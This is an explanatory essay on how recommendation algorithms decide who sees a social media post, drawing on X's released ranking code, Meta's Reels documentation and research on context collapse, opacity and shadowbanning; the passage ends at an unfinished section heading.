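# Opaque recommendation algorithms and user control over who sees a post

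## How ranked feeds changed who sees a post

A feed is the scrolling list of posts that a social media app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok shows when a person opens it. Early platforms showed posts from accounts the person had chosen to follow, newest first. On most large platforms today, software called a ranking system, or recommendation algorithm, picks and orders the posts separately for each viewer, and many of them come from accounts the viewer has never followed. The system is opaque to most people who depend on it, so someone whose post reached forty people, or forty thousand, usually cannot find out why.

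The accounts people followed used to fill their feeds, and an account's followers gave its owner a rough idea of who would read a post. Ranking has weakened both connections, and most of the controls that platforms offer deal only with what users see in their own feeds.

### From followers to recommendations

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Narayanan describes three ways a post can spread. Under the subscription model, it goes to the people who subscribed to its author. Under the network model, those people can also share it with their own followers, who can share it again. Under the algorithmic model, the system shows it to whoever seems likely to engage with it (to like it, comment or keep watching), regardless of who follows whom. These models are idealised, and almost every real platform mixes them.

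Facebook and Twitter both began close to the subscription model because neither had a way to reshare posts early on. Resharing moved them to the network model, which Twitter used almost exclusively until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. People usually mean the network model when they say "chronological feed", although retweets could already bring posts from strangers into it.

Facebook started ranking posts in the late 2000s. By 2010 it sorted each user's feed with a formula named EdgeRank, which multiplied the user's closeness to the poster by a weight for the type of post and divided the result by the post's age. The feed still consisted mostly of things that friends had posted or shared, and the formula changed only their order. But the order largely determines which followers see a post at all, because people don't read to the bottom of their feeds. Instagram, which also moved to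 ranking in 2016, reported that its users were seeing only 30% of the posts in their feeds that year.

Companies defend ranking by arguing that the alternative is worse. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that a chronological feed fills up with companies, brands and publishers, and that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people switch recommendations off, according to The Next Web's *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. Instagram sells engagement to advertisers, so a drop doesn't by itself show that users are worse off, but Mosseri said that satisfaction scores fall too.

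TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance launched in 2016 and brought to the United States in 2018, went much further. Its main screen, the For You page, shows videos that the system picks from across the app by predicting what each viewer will want to watch next. TikTok executives testified in an American antitrust case that the app runs on a "content graph", a map of interests, whereas Facebook grew out of a "social graph", a map of who knows whom. TikTok later added a tab for friends' videos, but the FTC (2025), the US competition regulator that brought the case, noted in its brief that the tab drew only "very miniscule" use after three years.

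Xiaohongshu (known in English as rednote) also came to rely on recommendations, but it started in China in 2013 as a shopping guide for women. It grew into a general social platform with over 209 million monthly users by 2024, and it opens on a two-column page of recommended posts. In *Hashtag Re-Appropriation for Audience Control on Recommendation-Driven Social Media Xiaohongshu (rednote)*, Wan, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe it as delivering posts across the entire platform, well beyond the author's followers, according to users' behaviour and interests. A platform is recommendation-driven if most posts reach people because the system selected them, and follower-based if most posts reach people through connections that users made.

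Some apps combine a feed of posts from chosen accounts with one drawn from the whole platform. *Form-From* (Zhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) classifies social media designs by whether the posts a user sees come from a shared space such as a chat channel, a network of chosen accounts, or a "commons" that includes everything on the platform. Instagram launched as a network, but Reels, the short-video feature added in 2020, belongs to the commons category, as does TikTok. The paper also traces a shift in new designs from shared spaces in the 1970s and 1980s to networks in the 1990s through the 2010s, and now towards the commons.

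### One post in three feeds

Suppose a nurse with 200 followers posts a photo of her coffee after a night shift, with a caption saying she has had enough of her ward. Her account is public, and she has not limited who can see the post.

In a time-ordered feed of followed accounts, the post appears in the feeds of those 200 people. Some will miss it because they don't open the app until evening, when newer posts have pushed it down. She can't say exactly who saw it, but she knows who her followers are and that the feed puts newer posts first, so she can make a reasonable guess. If a follower reshares the post, it also appears in the feeds of that person's followers. It can spread widely this way, but only if people who have read it decide to share it at each step.

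A ranked feed of followed accounts draws on the same accounts as a chronological one, but it doesn't simply show the newest posts first. When a nurse posts a photo, her sister, who likes everything she posts, probably finds it at the top of her feed. An old classmate who scrolls for ten minutes that evening may never reach it, because the system put thirty other posts first. The nurse still knows roughly who could see the photo, but she has lost most of her basis for guessing who did.

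In a recommendation-driven feed, anyone on the platform might see a post. If a nurse with 200 followers posts something, the feed might show it to other nurses, to people who linger on pictures of coffee, or to her ward manager, who doesn't follow her but watches a lot of videos about hospitals. Most of her followers may not see it. The follower list no longer limits who can see a post, and it doesn't guarantee that any followers will.

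A user's earlier posts are also a poor guide to how many people will see the next one. Narayanan cites figures from 2022 in which an account's most-viewed TikTok video had, on average, 64 times the views of its median video. On YouTube, where subscriptions affect reach somewhat more, the ratio was 40. Narayanan concludes that the less a platform relies on the network of who follows whom, the less people can predict or control the reach of their posts. No platform ignores this network completely, so followers still help, but ordinary users can't look up how much.

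### How far the shift has gone

The best public numbers come from the antitrust case in which the FTC argued that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking". Meta won, largely because its apps no longer look much like social networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Americans in January 2025 spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. They spent more than half of their Instagram time on Reels, which the court described as entirely "unconnected", Meta's word for content from accounts the viewer has neither friended nor followed. Over the previous two years, the share of time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram.

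The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that users spent 51% of their time on Instagram watching Reels in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land.

Facebook's main feed is more mixed. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts unconnected posts at 36.6% of US Feed views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 39.0% in the first. Friends, groups and followed pages together supplied 49.6%, and events and other minor sources made up the rest. These figures count a glance at a photo the same as a two-minute video, and they exclude advertisements and anything people watch outside the Feed. They don't contradict the court's figures on time, but they show that strangers have only partly replaced friends on Facebook.

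People may also still see many posts from friends even as those posts become a smaller share of what they see. Testifying as the FTC's expert in *FTC v. Meta*, Hemphill (2025) calculated that the average daily user in the United States still saw about 58 pieces of friends' content a day on Facebook in January 2025, and about 20 on Instagram. Hemphill argued that Reels had mostly added time to the apps rather than taking it from the older feeds. The FTC lost on the question of which companies Meta competes with, which does not undermine these counts. Someone who posts for friends on Facebook is still likely to reach some of them, but the post competes with far more material than it used to, and on Reels it goes mainly to people who aren't friends.

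This complicates a contrast that Wan and colleagues draw between Xiaohongshu and "network-based" platforms, which they say include Facebook and Instagram. The contrast fits the history of those apps and parts of them today, but it no longer describes how people spend most of their time on Instagram.

The court gave several reasons for the change, some of which have little to do with algorithms. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. Friend lists filled up with old acquaintances from summer camps and past jobs. TikTok's success pushed Meta to copy it. People also posted less in public, preferring to message a few friends or a group chat, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show, and recommendations partly filled the gap.

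### The audience a person has in mind

People who post have always had to guess who is reading. *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (Marwick and boyd, 2010) is the standard account of how they do it. Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users questions such as "Who do you imagine reading your tweets?" and received 226 responses from 181 people. They sought a range of answers rather than a representative sample. Some people wrote for friends, and some said they wrote only for themselves. One pictured "a fellow nerd". Several users with very large followings thought of their readers as fans or market segments, and a social media strategist at the *New York Times* used software to find out what interested her 472,000 followers.

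Marwick and boyd call this mental picture the imagined audience. It may be entirely different from the actual audience, the people who were shown the post. A follower list doesn't identify the actual audience, because not every follower reads every tweet and retweets can reach people who aren't on the list. They noted that most tweets had few readers, but most users didn't know who those readers were. Twitter didn't yet rank posts at the time, so ranking can't have created the mismatch, but it did remove some of the clues people used to guess their audience, such as the time of posting and the follower list.

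The second idea they helped to establish is context collapse, which happens when a platform flattens several audiences into one. Face to face, people talk differently to a boss, a parent and a close friend, and they can usually see who is listening. A single post has to serve for all three. Marwick and boyd borrow the example of Stokely Carmichael, a Black Power advocate who had one speaking style for Black audiences and another for white ones. On a national television broadcast he had to choose, and he used the first, which alienated many white viewers. On Twitter, some people handled this problem by writing for a "nightmare reader", the most sensitive person who might be looking, and so avoided whole subjects. Making an account private only partly helped, since the approved followers could still include colleagues, relatives and friends who would never otherwise be in one room.

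Posters sometimes want context collapse. Davis and Jurgenson call it context *collusion* when someone brings audiences together on purpose, and context *collision* when it happens without anyone intending it. Announcing a new baby to everyone at once would be collusion. The ward manager coming across the nurse's complaint would be a collision. Most of the trouble with recommendation-driven feeds is collision, because the poster doesn't choose which groups come together and may never learn that they did.

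Szabla and Blommaert object that people who write about context collapse assume an earlier time when communication was simple and everyone knew who was listening. The objection has merit, and Marwick and boyd partly concede it when they call the belief that we speak only to the people in front of us "in many ways a fantasy". A weaker version of the concept still holds, because even though audiences were never perfectly separate, some arrangements make keeping them apart much harder than others do.

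It is unclear whether recommendation makes context collapse worse. Sarmiento (2024) argues that two decades of platform design and mass adoption have increased public broadcasting and, with it, context collapse, which was especially strong among the study's teenage participants. But a system that matches posts to interests could in principle find an audience closer to the one the poster imagined than a follower list full of relatives and former colleagues would be. The nurse's post might reach two hundred sympathetic nurses or her manager, and her screen won't show which when she posts. Wan and colleagues give the example of Black Twitter, the loose community of Black users on that platform, where posts written for insiders sometimes reach outsiders who misread them.

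### Four questions about prediction and control

User agency, as the term is used here, means being able to foresee what one's choices will do on a platform and to bring about the result one wants. Wan and colleagues distinguish agency over what people see from agency over who sees their posts. Dividing each of these into prediction and control gives four questions:

1. Can a user predict what they will see?
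2. Can a user control what they will see?
3. Can a user predict who will see their posts?
4. Can a user control who will see their posts?

Users who can control who sees a post can't always predict who will, and some can predict its spread without being able to control it. Someone who limits a post to friends can't tell which of those friends will come across it. Someone else may be quite sure that an angry post about an employer will spread, but have no way to stop that except by deleting the post.

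The bigger gap is between the first two questions and the last two. In June 2026 Mosseri wrote, as quoted by Social Media Today, that choosing whom to follow had once been a meaningful way for people to shape their own experience, but "that tool quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed. His complaint is about what people see, and so is the remedy Australia was consulting on in September 2026, a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. If the nurse turned it off, her own feed would change. The ranking system would still determine who saw her post, because her audience depends on other people's feeds, and most of those people might leave ranking on.

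## How a ranking system chooses a post's viewers

A ranking system builds a viewer's feed each time that person opens or refreshes the app, rather than choosing an audience for each post. The nurse's photo therefore goes through selection once for each feed it might join, and the result can differ each time.

X, formerly Twitter, has published more about this process than its large rivals have. It released code for its default feed, "For You", in January 2026 and larger versions in May and August. The notes released with the May version (X, 2026) describe the same steps as the January notes, and the August version supplied most of the numbers.

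### Finding candidates

Suppose an old classmate of the nurse opens X. The system first loads his recent likes, replies and reposts, the accounts he follows, and the accounts and words he has blocked or muted. Then it gathers candidates, posts that could go into his feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, puts their number at a few thousand.

Some candidates come from accounts he follows. X keeps recent posts from all users in an in-memory store named Thunder and looks up the ones from those accounts. If he follows the nurse, her photo should be among them while it is still recent.

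Posts by strangers are harder to search because there are millions of them. A model named Phoenix uses each viewer's features and past behaviour to compute a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also computes a vector of the same length for each post. To measure how well a viewer and a post match, the system multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. It keeps the posts with the highest totals. For example, if vectors had only two numbers, a viewer at (2, 1) would get 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 with a post at (3, 0) and 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 with a post at (0, 3), so the first post would be the better match. Real vectors are much longer (256 numbers in a small demonstration model that X released in May). Training sets their values, and engineers don't choose what each number represents.

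A photo posted a minute ago has no likes for the ranking system to use. According to *For You Algorithm Deep Dive* (dicemanorama, 2026), a walkthrough of the May code, a separate service computes numbers for a new post from its text and images. This service also looks for spam and applies stricter standards to accounts that are new or have few followers. If no source picks the photo for a particular viewer, the later steps never consider it.

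### Removing posts before scoring

The system next removes candidates that this viewer shouldn't get: duplicates, old posts, his own posts, posts he has already seen, subscriber-only posts he hasn't paid for, posts containing words he has muted, and posts by accounts he has blocked or muted.

Most of these filters serve the viewer, but one also serves the author. In dicemanorama's list, the filter for blocked accounts works in both directions, so it also removes posts by anyone who has blocked the viewer. If the nurse has blocked her ward manager, the system removes her photo from the manager's candidates without ever scoring it. Anything she does to make the photo more or less appealing to the manager matters only if the photo gets past the filters.

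### Predicting reactions and adding them up

A second part of Phoenix then estimates how the viewer would react to each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network also used in chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by Elon Musk's company xAI. It uses the viewer's history and the post to estimate the probability of many actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, opening the author's profile, following the author, pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. X's notes from January and May list 15 of these predictions, while the August code has about sixty.

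The system combines the predictions into one number:

**score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)**

Actions that X wants to encourage have positive weights, and actions that suggest annoyance have negative ones. The following example uses invented weights and probabilities for just three actions. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50.

| | Like (weight 1) | Reply (weight 10) | Block (weight −50) | Score |
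|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 | 0.001 × −50 = −0.05 | 0.25 |
| Viewer B | 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 | 0.005 × −50 = −0.25 | 0 |

Viewer B is more likely than Viewer A to like the nurse's photo, but the photo scores zero for B because a half-percent chance of a block cancels out the rest of the score. If the nurse could judge only by likes, she would consider B the better audience.

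The photo also scores higher for A than for B with X's real weights. In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a block −31.2. If we use the invented probabilities from the table and ignore every other action, the photo scores about 0.12 for A and −0.03 for B.

A good score doesn't guarantee the photo a place in A's feed, because other posts may score higher. X's system selects the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows 35 of them, keeping the rest in reserve in case a later check removes some. The same photo could score 0.25 for Viewer A on two mornings, with A's history unchanged. If 50 other candidates score higher on the first morning, the photo isn't selected. If only 20 do on the second, it ranks 21st and A probably scrolls past it.

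X designed the model so that candidate posts can't affect one another's predictions, which lets the system store scores and reuse them. Competing posts affect a post's rank but not its score, and its rank determines who sees it.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

Many people misunderstood the August weights. A report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5, so they concluded that a single report wipes out 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk told readers in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that one angry person's report does more damage than 400 likes can repair.

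But the formula multiplies each weight by a probability, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian account of the release, X added a note to the code the next day explaining that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to make any difference. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it (invented figures again), the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

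The same reasoning applies to copying a post's link, which has the largest positive weight among the familiar actions, 20. People rarely copy links, and an author who urges readers to do so doesn't get credit equal to 40 likes each time someone does.

Actual reports may still hurt a post in ways the formula doesn't include. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that they could influence the model's training or X's moderation.

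### Adjustments after the sum

X says in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That fairly describes how the model predicts reactions, but people at X still choose the weight given to each predicted reaction and have written several rules that then change a post's score or position.

One adjustment favours original posts from accounts the viewer follows. The system multiplies the scores of all other posts by 0.75, including replies and reposts from followed accounts. If Viewer A doesn't follow the nurse, her post's score drops from 0.25 to about 0.19.

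Another rule stops one person from filling the feed. The system multiplies the score of an author's *n*th-highest-scoring post by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^(*n*−1). The top post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third keeps about 44%. The multiplier never falls below 25%. If the nurse posts three times after her shift, two of those posts will score lower than they would have alone.

The system may also raise a post to around the 15th or 16th place in a viewer's feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions. Antipov adds that the post must be less than 24 hours old and that some settings vary between experimental groups. The nurse qualifies, but so do many other small accounts, and the system raises only one such post per feed.

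X can change these rules at any time. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026 X began to favour people who follow each other. In the August code, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20 when the viewer and the author follow each other. If the model gives the old classmate a 2% chance of replying to the nurse, that part of her score goes from 0.10 to 0.40. If it predicts that he never replies to anyone, she gains almost nothing. Either way, her reach could have changed that month even if she kept posting the same things.

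After ranking, X applies a separate set of visibility rules to determine whether to show the post, show it behind a warning, or drop it. These rules are stricter for viewers who don't follow the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply only to them. Some of these checks rely on spam detectors that X tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so they also flag innocent posts. An author's followers may therefore see a post that the system withholds from everyone else, which is one form of reduced distribution. Finally, the system can reorder the remaining posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable material.

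### What the author can't see

The nurse chose her photo and caption and can read the August code, but she still lacks most of what she would need to work out who will see the photo.

The nurse doesn't have the viewers' histories. The same photo gets different scores for A and B because they have behaved differently, perhaps towards posts that had nothing to do with her. Those histories also keep changing. If A spends the afternoon replying to complaints about hospitals, by evening the model may rate A as more likely to reply to the nurse.

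She can't see the competing posts either. Her photo is ranked against a different set of candidates for each of thousands of viewers. Timing also has a small effect, because X can reuse a viewer's scored candidates for three minutes. A photo posted in that interval may have to wait until the next full search.

People who post often assume that reactions in the first few minutes determine how many people will see a post. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) shows when that would be true, using a simulated social network of 1,000 users run for 30 simulated days under six ranking rules. Users chose posts from their feeds at random to react to, so no post had an advantage in quality. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly, because posts that happened to get early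 reactions stayed visible.

The link was weaker when the popularity ranking prioritized accounts that each user followed, although this version also shifted attention towards people who already had many connections. The link disappeared under collaborative filtering, a method that recommends what users with similar tastes have liked. Morini and colleagues deliberately kept the rules simple and didn't try to reproduce any real platform. Their result is useful mainly because it shows that early likes matter under some ranking rules but not necessarily under others.

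X's system doesn't match any of the six. Its published formula doesn't count likes, so early likes don't directly raise the score, though they can still help indirectly. A repost shows the photo to the reposter's followers, and by Antipov's account of X's code comments, a reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave in similar ways. The nurse's photo may reach more nurses if the first people to see it are other nurses who reply, but it may not spread if they are coffee enthusiasts who lose interest at the caption. She can see who liked it and replied, but not who scrolled past, who pressed "not interested", or what the model learned from either.

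### How much X has made public

Checking how a ranking system treats a post requires at least the code, the weights, the trained model that produces the probabilities, and the data used to train that model. X has never released all four.

| Release | Code | Weights | Trained model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | Core ranking steps, no advertising code | No | No | No |
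| May 2026 | Adds advertising and content checks, with some parts missing | No | Small demonstration model | Demonstration set of sports posts |
| August 2026 | Adds filters and training code, with some parts missing | Yes | Live model withheld | Synthetic data only |

The 2023 release came a few months after Musk bought the company, which was still named Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time that the release included the ranking formula and a table of weights, with a heavy penalty for predicted negative feedback. Twitter had already updated the file once within days, and the Institute warned that the table would stay useful only if the company kept updating it. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release "highly redacted" and incomplete, but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The technologist Anil Dash told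 Fortune (2023) that it was "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo" (GitHub is a site where programmers share code).

In January 2026 X published a new system without any weights. PPC Land (2026) also found no trained model, no training data and nothing about advertising, although Musk had promised the advertising code ten days earlier. The May version filled some of these gaps but had others. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras traced what the files referred to and found that the program that assembles the feed wouldn't compile, because it depends on a shared module that X hadn't included. The instructions for the AI model that judges posts for quality and spam were also missing.

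Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argued in January that X's new code was less transparent than it looked. In the institute's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he said that earlier versions had openly shown special treatment of Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. In the new version, any such preference would be inside the trained model, where reading the code would not reveal it. He also said that the model does favour right-wing populists, because it has learned to prioritise posts that attract attention, and theirs attract a lot.

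The first part of this criticism is strong. The second may be right, although the statement describes a plausible mechanism but includes no measurement. Published code isn't enough to settle the question, so researchers would need the live model or data on what X shows people.

The August release addressed one complaint by publishing the weights, but it didn't address Wiedemann's main point. According to Slashdot, it also made the repository 10 to 15 times larger. Readers can now see that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like of the same probability, but not why the model gives the nurse's photo a 2% chance of a reply from one viewer and 0.2% from another. Most of the difference between viewers comes from these predictions. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists the live model among the omissions, along with the advertising auction and several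 of the cutoffs that determine when a safety rule applies.

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company was publishing its code because it wanted people to audit and criticise it, and that X would listen, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*. He said the aim was a system that people like, trust and find fair. Musk had made a similar argument in 2023, when he predicted that the release would be "incredibly embarrassing at first" but would lead to better recommendations, according to TechCrunch's *X open sources its algorithm while facing a transparency fine*.

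Within days of the August release, outsiders had worked out how much the system lowers the ranking of posts from accounts a viewer doesn't follow, how it limits repeat posting and how it boosts small accounts. Authors could previously only guess at these rules. X also publicly cleared up the confusion over reports. But Malk's thread turned the weights into tips for getting more reach, which is the risk of gaming that the Knight First Amendment Institute had raised in 2023.

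X has a mixed record of keeping its promises. Musk said in January that new versions would come every four weeks, but the next update in X's notes is dated 15 May. In July, he promised to publish the company's entire codebase after a security review, though Hutchinson (2026) observed in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Musk also promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without that check, readers have only X's word that its servers run the published code, and even a perfect match wouldn't by itself give authors more control over who sees their posts.

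### Meta's descriptions of its own systems

Meta describes its ranking systems in prose instead of publishing their code. Its *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system*, updated in November 2025, explains how Instagram chooses and orders the short videos in Reels. The steps resemble X's. The system collects reels from accounts the viewer follows and reels similar to ones the viewer has recently engaged with. A lightweight model cuts these down to about 100, and other processes remove material that breaks the rules or that Instagram won't recommend. The system then makes more extensive predictions about the remaining reels, gives each one a relevance score, and sorts them.

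Meta names many of the predictions, including whether the viewer will comment, reshare the reel, follow its author, watch for less than three seconds, or watch more of it than 95% of people who watched reels of the same length. For each one, it lists some of the signals used. The comment prediction, for example, depends partly on which authors the viewer has commented on in the past hour and how long people in the viewer's country have spent on the reel.

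A reader without programming experience can learn more from this list than from X's code, and the list is also clearer about the effect of early reactions. Several signals are totals from other viewers, such as how many people have liked a reel and how often people skipped it within two seconds. What the first viewers of a reel do therefore directly affects the predictions for later viewers, though Meta doesn't reveal how strongly.

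Meta gives no weights and doesn't explain how the predictions combine into the relevance score, so readers can't use the page to work out why a reel scored higher for Viewer A than for Viewer B, even with made-up probabilities. Meta also warns that the models and their signals change frequently.

The only options the page lists for customising Reels are for viewers, who can, for example, mark a reel "not interested" or change how much sensitive content appears.

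## The argument that opacity reduces user control

Many critics of ranked feeds go straight from the fact that outsiders can't see how the system works to the claim that users have lost control of their audience. Wan and colleagues, for example, write that a lack of transparency reduces people's agency over what they see and over who sees their posts. For someone who posts publicly on a recommendation-driven platform, the claim about who sees their posts has three premises and a conclusion:

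1. The ranking system determines who sees the post.
2. The author can't learn how a given choice, such as a caption or a posting time, will affect the ranking.
3. To control an outcome, a person must be able to foresee what their choices will do to it.
4. Therefore the author doesn't control who sees the post.

Premise 1 holds only for people the author hasn't excluded. The nurse can block her manager or limit her photo to friends, and both choices work independently of the score. Who sees the photo also depends on who opens the app.

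Premise 3 doesn't require the nurse to predict exactly who will see her photo. If she limits it to friends, she needs to know that strangers won't see it, but not which friends will. People can also control some things by trial and error. Someone in a shower can adjust the tap without predicting the temperature, because the water changes within seconds and the same turn has about the same effect each time. The nurse can't rely on this method because she can't post the same photo twice under the same conditions, and she can't tell from the view count whether her manager saw it.

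Foresight also comes in degrees. The nurse can safely guess that a complaint about her ward will interest more hospital staff than football fans. So the premises support a weaker claim than line 4, namely that authors have less control the worse they are at foreseeing the effects of their choices.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) is the usual starting point for premise 2. It distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring.

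One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. For example, outsiders can't look up the weights behind Instagram Reels, though Meta's engineers can. Another is a lack of technical skill. X's August code is public, but most people who post on X can't read it. The third is machine learning itself and the scale at which companies use it. Even an engineer with access to every file can't say in ordinary words what the 140th number in a post's vector means.

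All three kinds of opacity support premise 2, but none supports premise 1 or premise 3. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and a programmer friend or a good walkthrough could make up for the nurse's lack of skill. Only the opacity of machine learning would keep premise 2 true after full disclosure and teaching, and it affects X's own engineers as well as the nurse.

Narayanan disputes the idea that these systems are hard to understand. He argues that it is straightforward to understand what they are trained to do and which inputs they use, and that people understand cars and smartphones well enough even though many of the details are proprietary. He treats corporate secrecy as a real but separate problem. He and Burrell disagree less than they seem to, since an outline of how a system works doesn't explain why a particular photo reached a particular person.

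Even an author who fully understands the rules might not be able to predict how far a post will spread. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network while the platform quietly made each user less likely to see it. A 10% reduction hardly changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. He chose the numbers for illustration, and real networks will differ. But if small changes can have effects this uneven, an author can't predict a post's audience just from knowing how a change affects its score.

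### Visibility as a reward

An author who can't foresee their audience may also behave differently. *Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012) develops this idea from the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a circular prison with a central watchtower. Prisoners can't tell whether a guard is watching, so they act as if one always is. The philosopher Michel Foucault used the design to explain how uncertainty can make people police themselves.

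Bucher argues that Facebook users face a "threat of invisibility", the constant possibility of disappearing from their friends' feeds because the system doesn't rate them as important enough. Visibility is scarce, and users earn it by posting, liking and commenting, which is also what Facebook wants them to do.

Bucher tested the scarcity claim on her own profile over two months in 2011 by comparing Facebook's ranked feed with its "Most Recent" feed. On one day in April, Most Recent showed 280 stories, while the ranked feed showed 45 over the same period, or 16% as many. Some of the 45 appeared only in the ranked feed, so Bucher estimated that a story's chance of selection was about 12%. For stories less than three hours old, the chance was 40 to 50%. In another sample of 42 posts, only three of the stories from friends had no likes or comments.

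These figures show that Facebook left out most stories on one profile. They can't show that the other stories appeared because of engagement, since, as Bucher points out, posts also get likes because they are visible. The wider theory also depends on people knowing or suspecting that a system ranks their posts. Bucher concedes that many ordinary users may not have known this, although businesses did. To someone who has never heard of ranking, a post with no likes looks like one their friends didn't care for.

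The article also gives a clear example of premise 2. Most users thought Facebook's Most Recent feed was complete. In February 2011, Facebook changed the feed's default setting to show only the friends and pages they interacted with most. Facebook didn't notify anyone, and the option to reverse the change was at the bottom of a menu. People whose friends seldom responded to them lost viewers that month without doing anything differently.

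Bucher's theory fits people who want more viewers. The nurse's worry about her manager is closer to the original Panopticon, because she can't tell whether her manager is looking and may write as if the manager is. On a recommendation-driven platform, she can have both worries about the same photo, because it may be shown to people on her ward but not to her friends.

### When a platform denies what users report

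Users who can't see inside the system can still compare results. If dozens of people lose most of their views after using the same hashtag, they have rough evidence that the hashtag is the cause. Kelley Cotter argues that platforms can undermine this source of knowledge too.

In *Playing the visibility game* (2019), Cotter described Instagram influencers as players in a game whose rules are in the algorithms. A later article, *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), draws on interviews with 17 influencers and on their online discussions to examine what happens when the company disputes what influencers report. Instagram denied in 2018 that shadowbanning existed. Mosseri repeated the denial and added that nobody is guaranteed a place in Explore, the app's page of recommended posts. His point about Explore was true, but it didn't address whether Instagram was limiting the reach of some accounts.

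Cotter describes "black box gaslighting," in which a company uses its standing as the authority on its own algorithm to make users doubt what they have learned from experience and to make critics sound less credible. The later article *Platform gaslighting* extends the idea to people who lost their accounts after malicious reports.

If Cotter is right, premise 2 gets stronger, because authors lose a way to learn about the system without seeing inside it. Interviews are good evidence that denials affected influencers' confidence, but not that Instagram had reduced any particular account's reach. Narayanan points out that reach normally varies so much that a bad week isn't suspicious in itself, so some users blame shadowbans that never happened, and real ones go unnoticed.

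The practice is well established. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, names YouTube and Facebook as the companies that have acknowledged it most clearly, under the label "borderline content". Instagram apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for wrongly demoting their hashtags, and since 2023 it has told users, on its Account Status page, whether their posts can be recommended to people who don't follow them. The flat denials that Cotter studied are therefore out of date. But *‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people who post pole dancing, which found that they learned from the notices that Instagram had detected a violation, but not how to avoid another. Pole dancers have had more trouble with Instagram than most users, so the survey can't show how the notices work for users in general.

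Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a shadowban. In *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), an essay for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Étienne Brown proposes the narrower term "hidden moderation". It applies when a platform limits a post's spread because it considers the post undesirable or close to breaking a rule, and doesn't tell the author. It doesn't cover a post that reaches few people because the system predicts little engagement.

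The difference between hidden moderation and an ordinary low score matters for user control. Hidden moderation follows a rule, and staff can usually look up what the platform did to the post, so the company could easily tell the author. Brown takes up an argument by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh that people subject to power have a right to an explanation, so that they can follow the rules and challenge mistakes. Some philosophers doubt that any such right exists. Vredenburgh limits it to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, and Brown thinks the largest platforms plausibly qualify. An ordinary low score gives the author much less to follow or challenge, since it may reflect only the recent behavior of a few thousand strangers.

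### Who bears more of the cost

Wan and colleagues argue that the same lack of control over who sees a post puts women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people at greater risk, because an unwanted viewer is more likely to harass them. Privacy settings let an author exclude specific accounts, but not people the author has never come across. Women on Xiaohongshu told the researchers that most of their abuse reports failed and that blocking men one at a time was endless, so some of them deleted posts or said nothing.

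This part of the argument is about harm, so it would hold even if the audience for everyone's posts were equally unpredictable. It depends on evidence about harassment, which is easier to collect than evidence about ranking.

It is harder to establish whether platforms also hold back marginalised groups' posts more than other people's. Wan and colleagues say in one place that a 2021 study of TikTok users by Karizat and colleagues found that TikTok "actively suppresses" such posts, and in another that it showed users often believe this happens. A study of users' beliefs can support only the second claim. In Are's judgment, women and marginalised communities are the main targets of shadowbanning, but Are also cites research in which many of those who believed they had been shadowbanned were Republican men. Users' beliefs are thus a poor guide to whose posts are suppressed, and the companies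 hold the records that could settle the matter.

### Predicting without seeing inside

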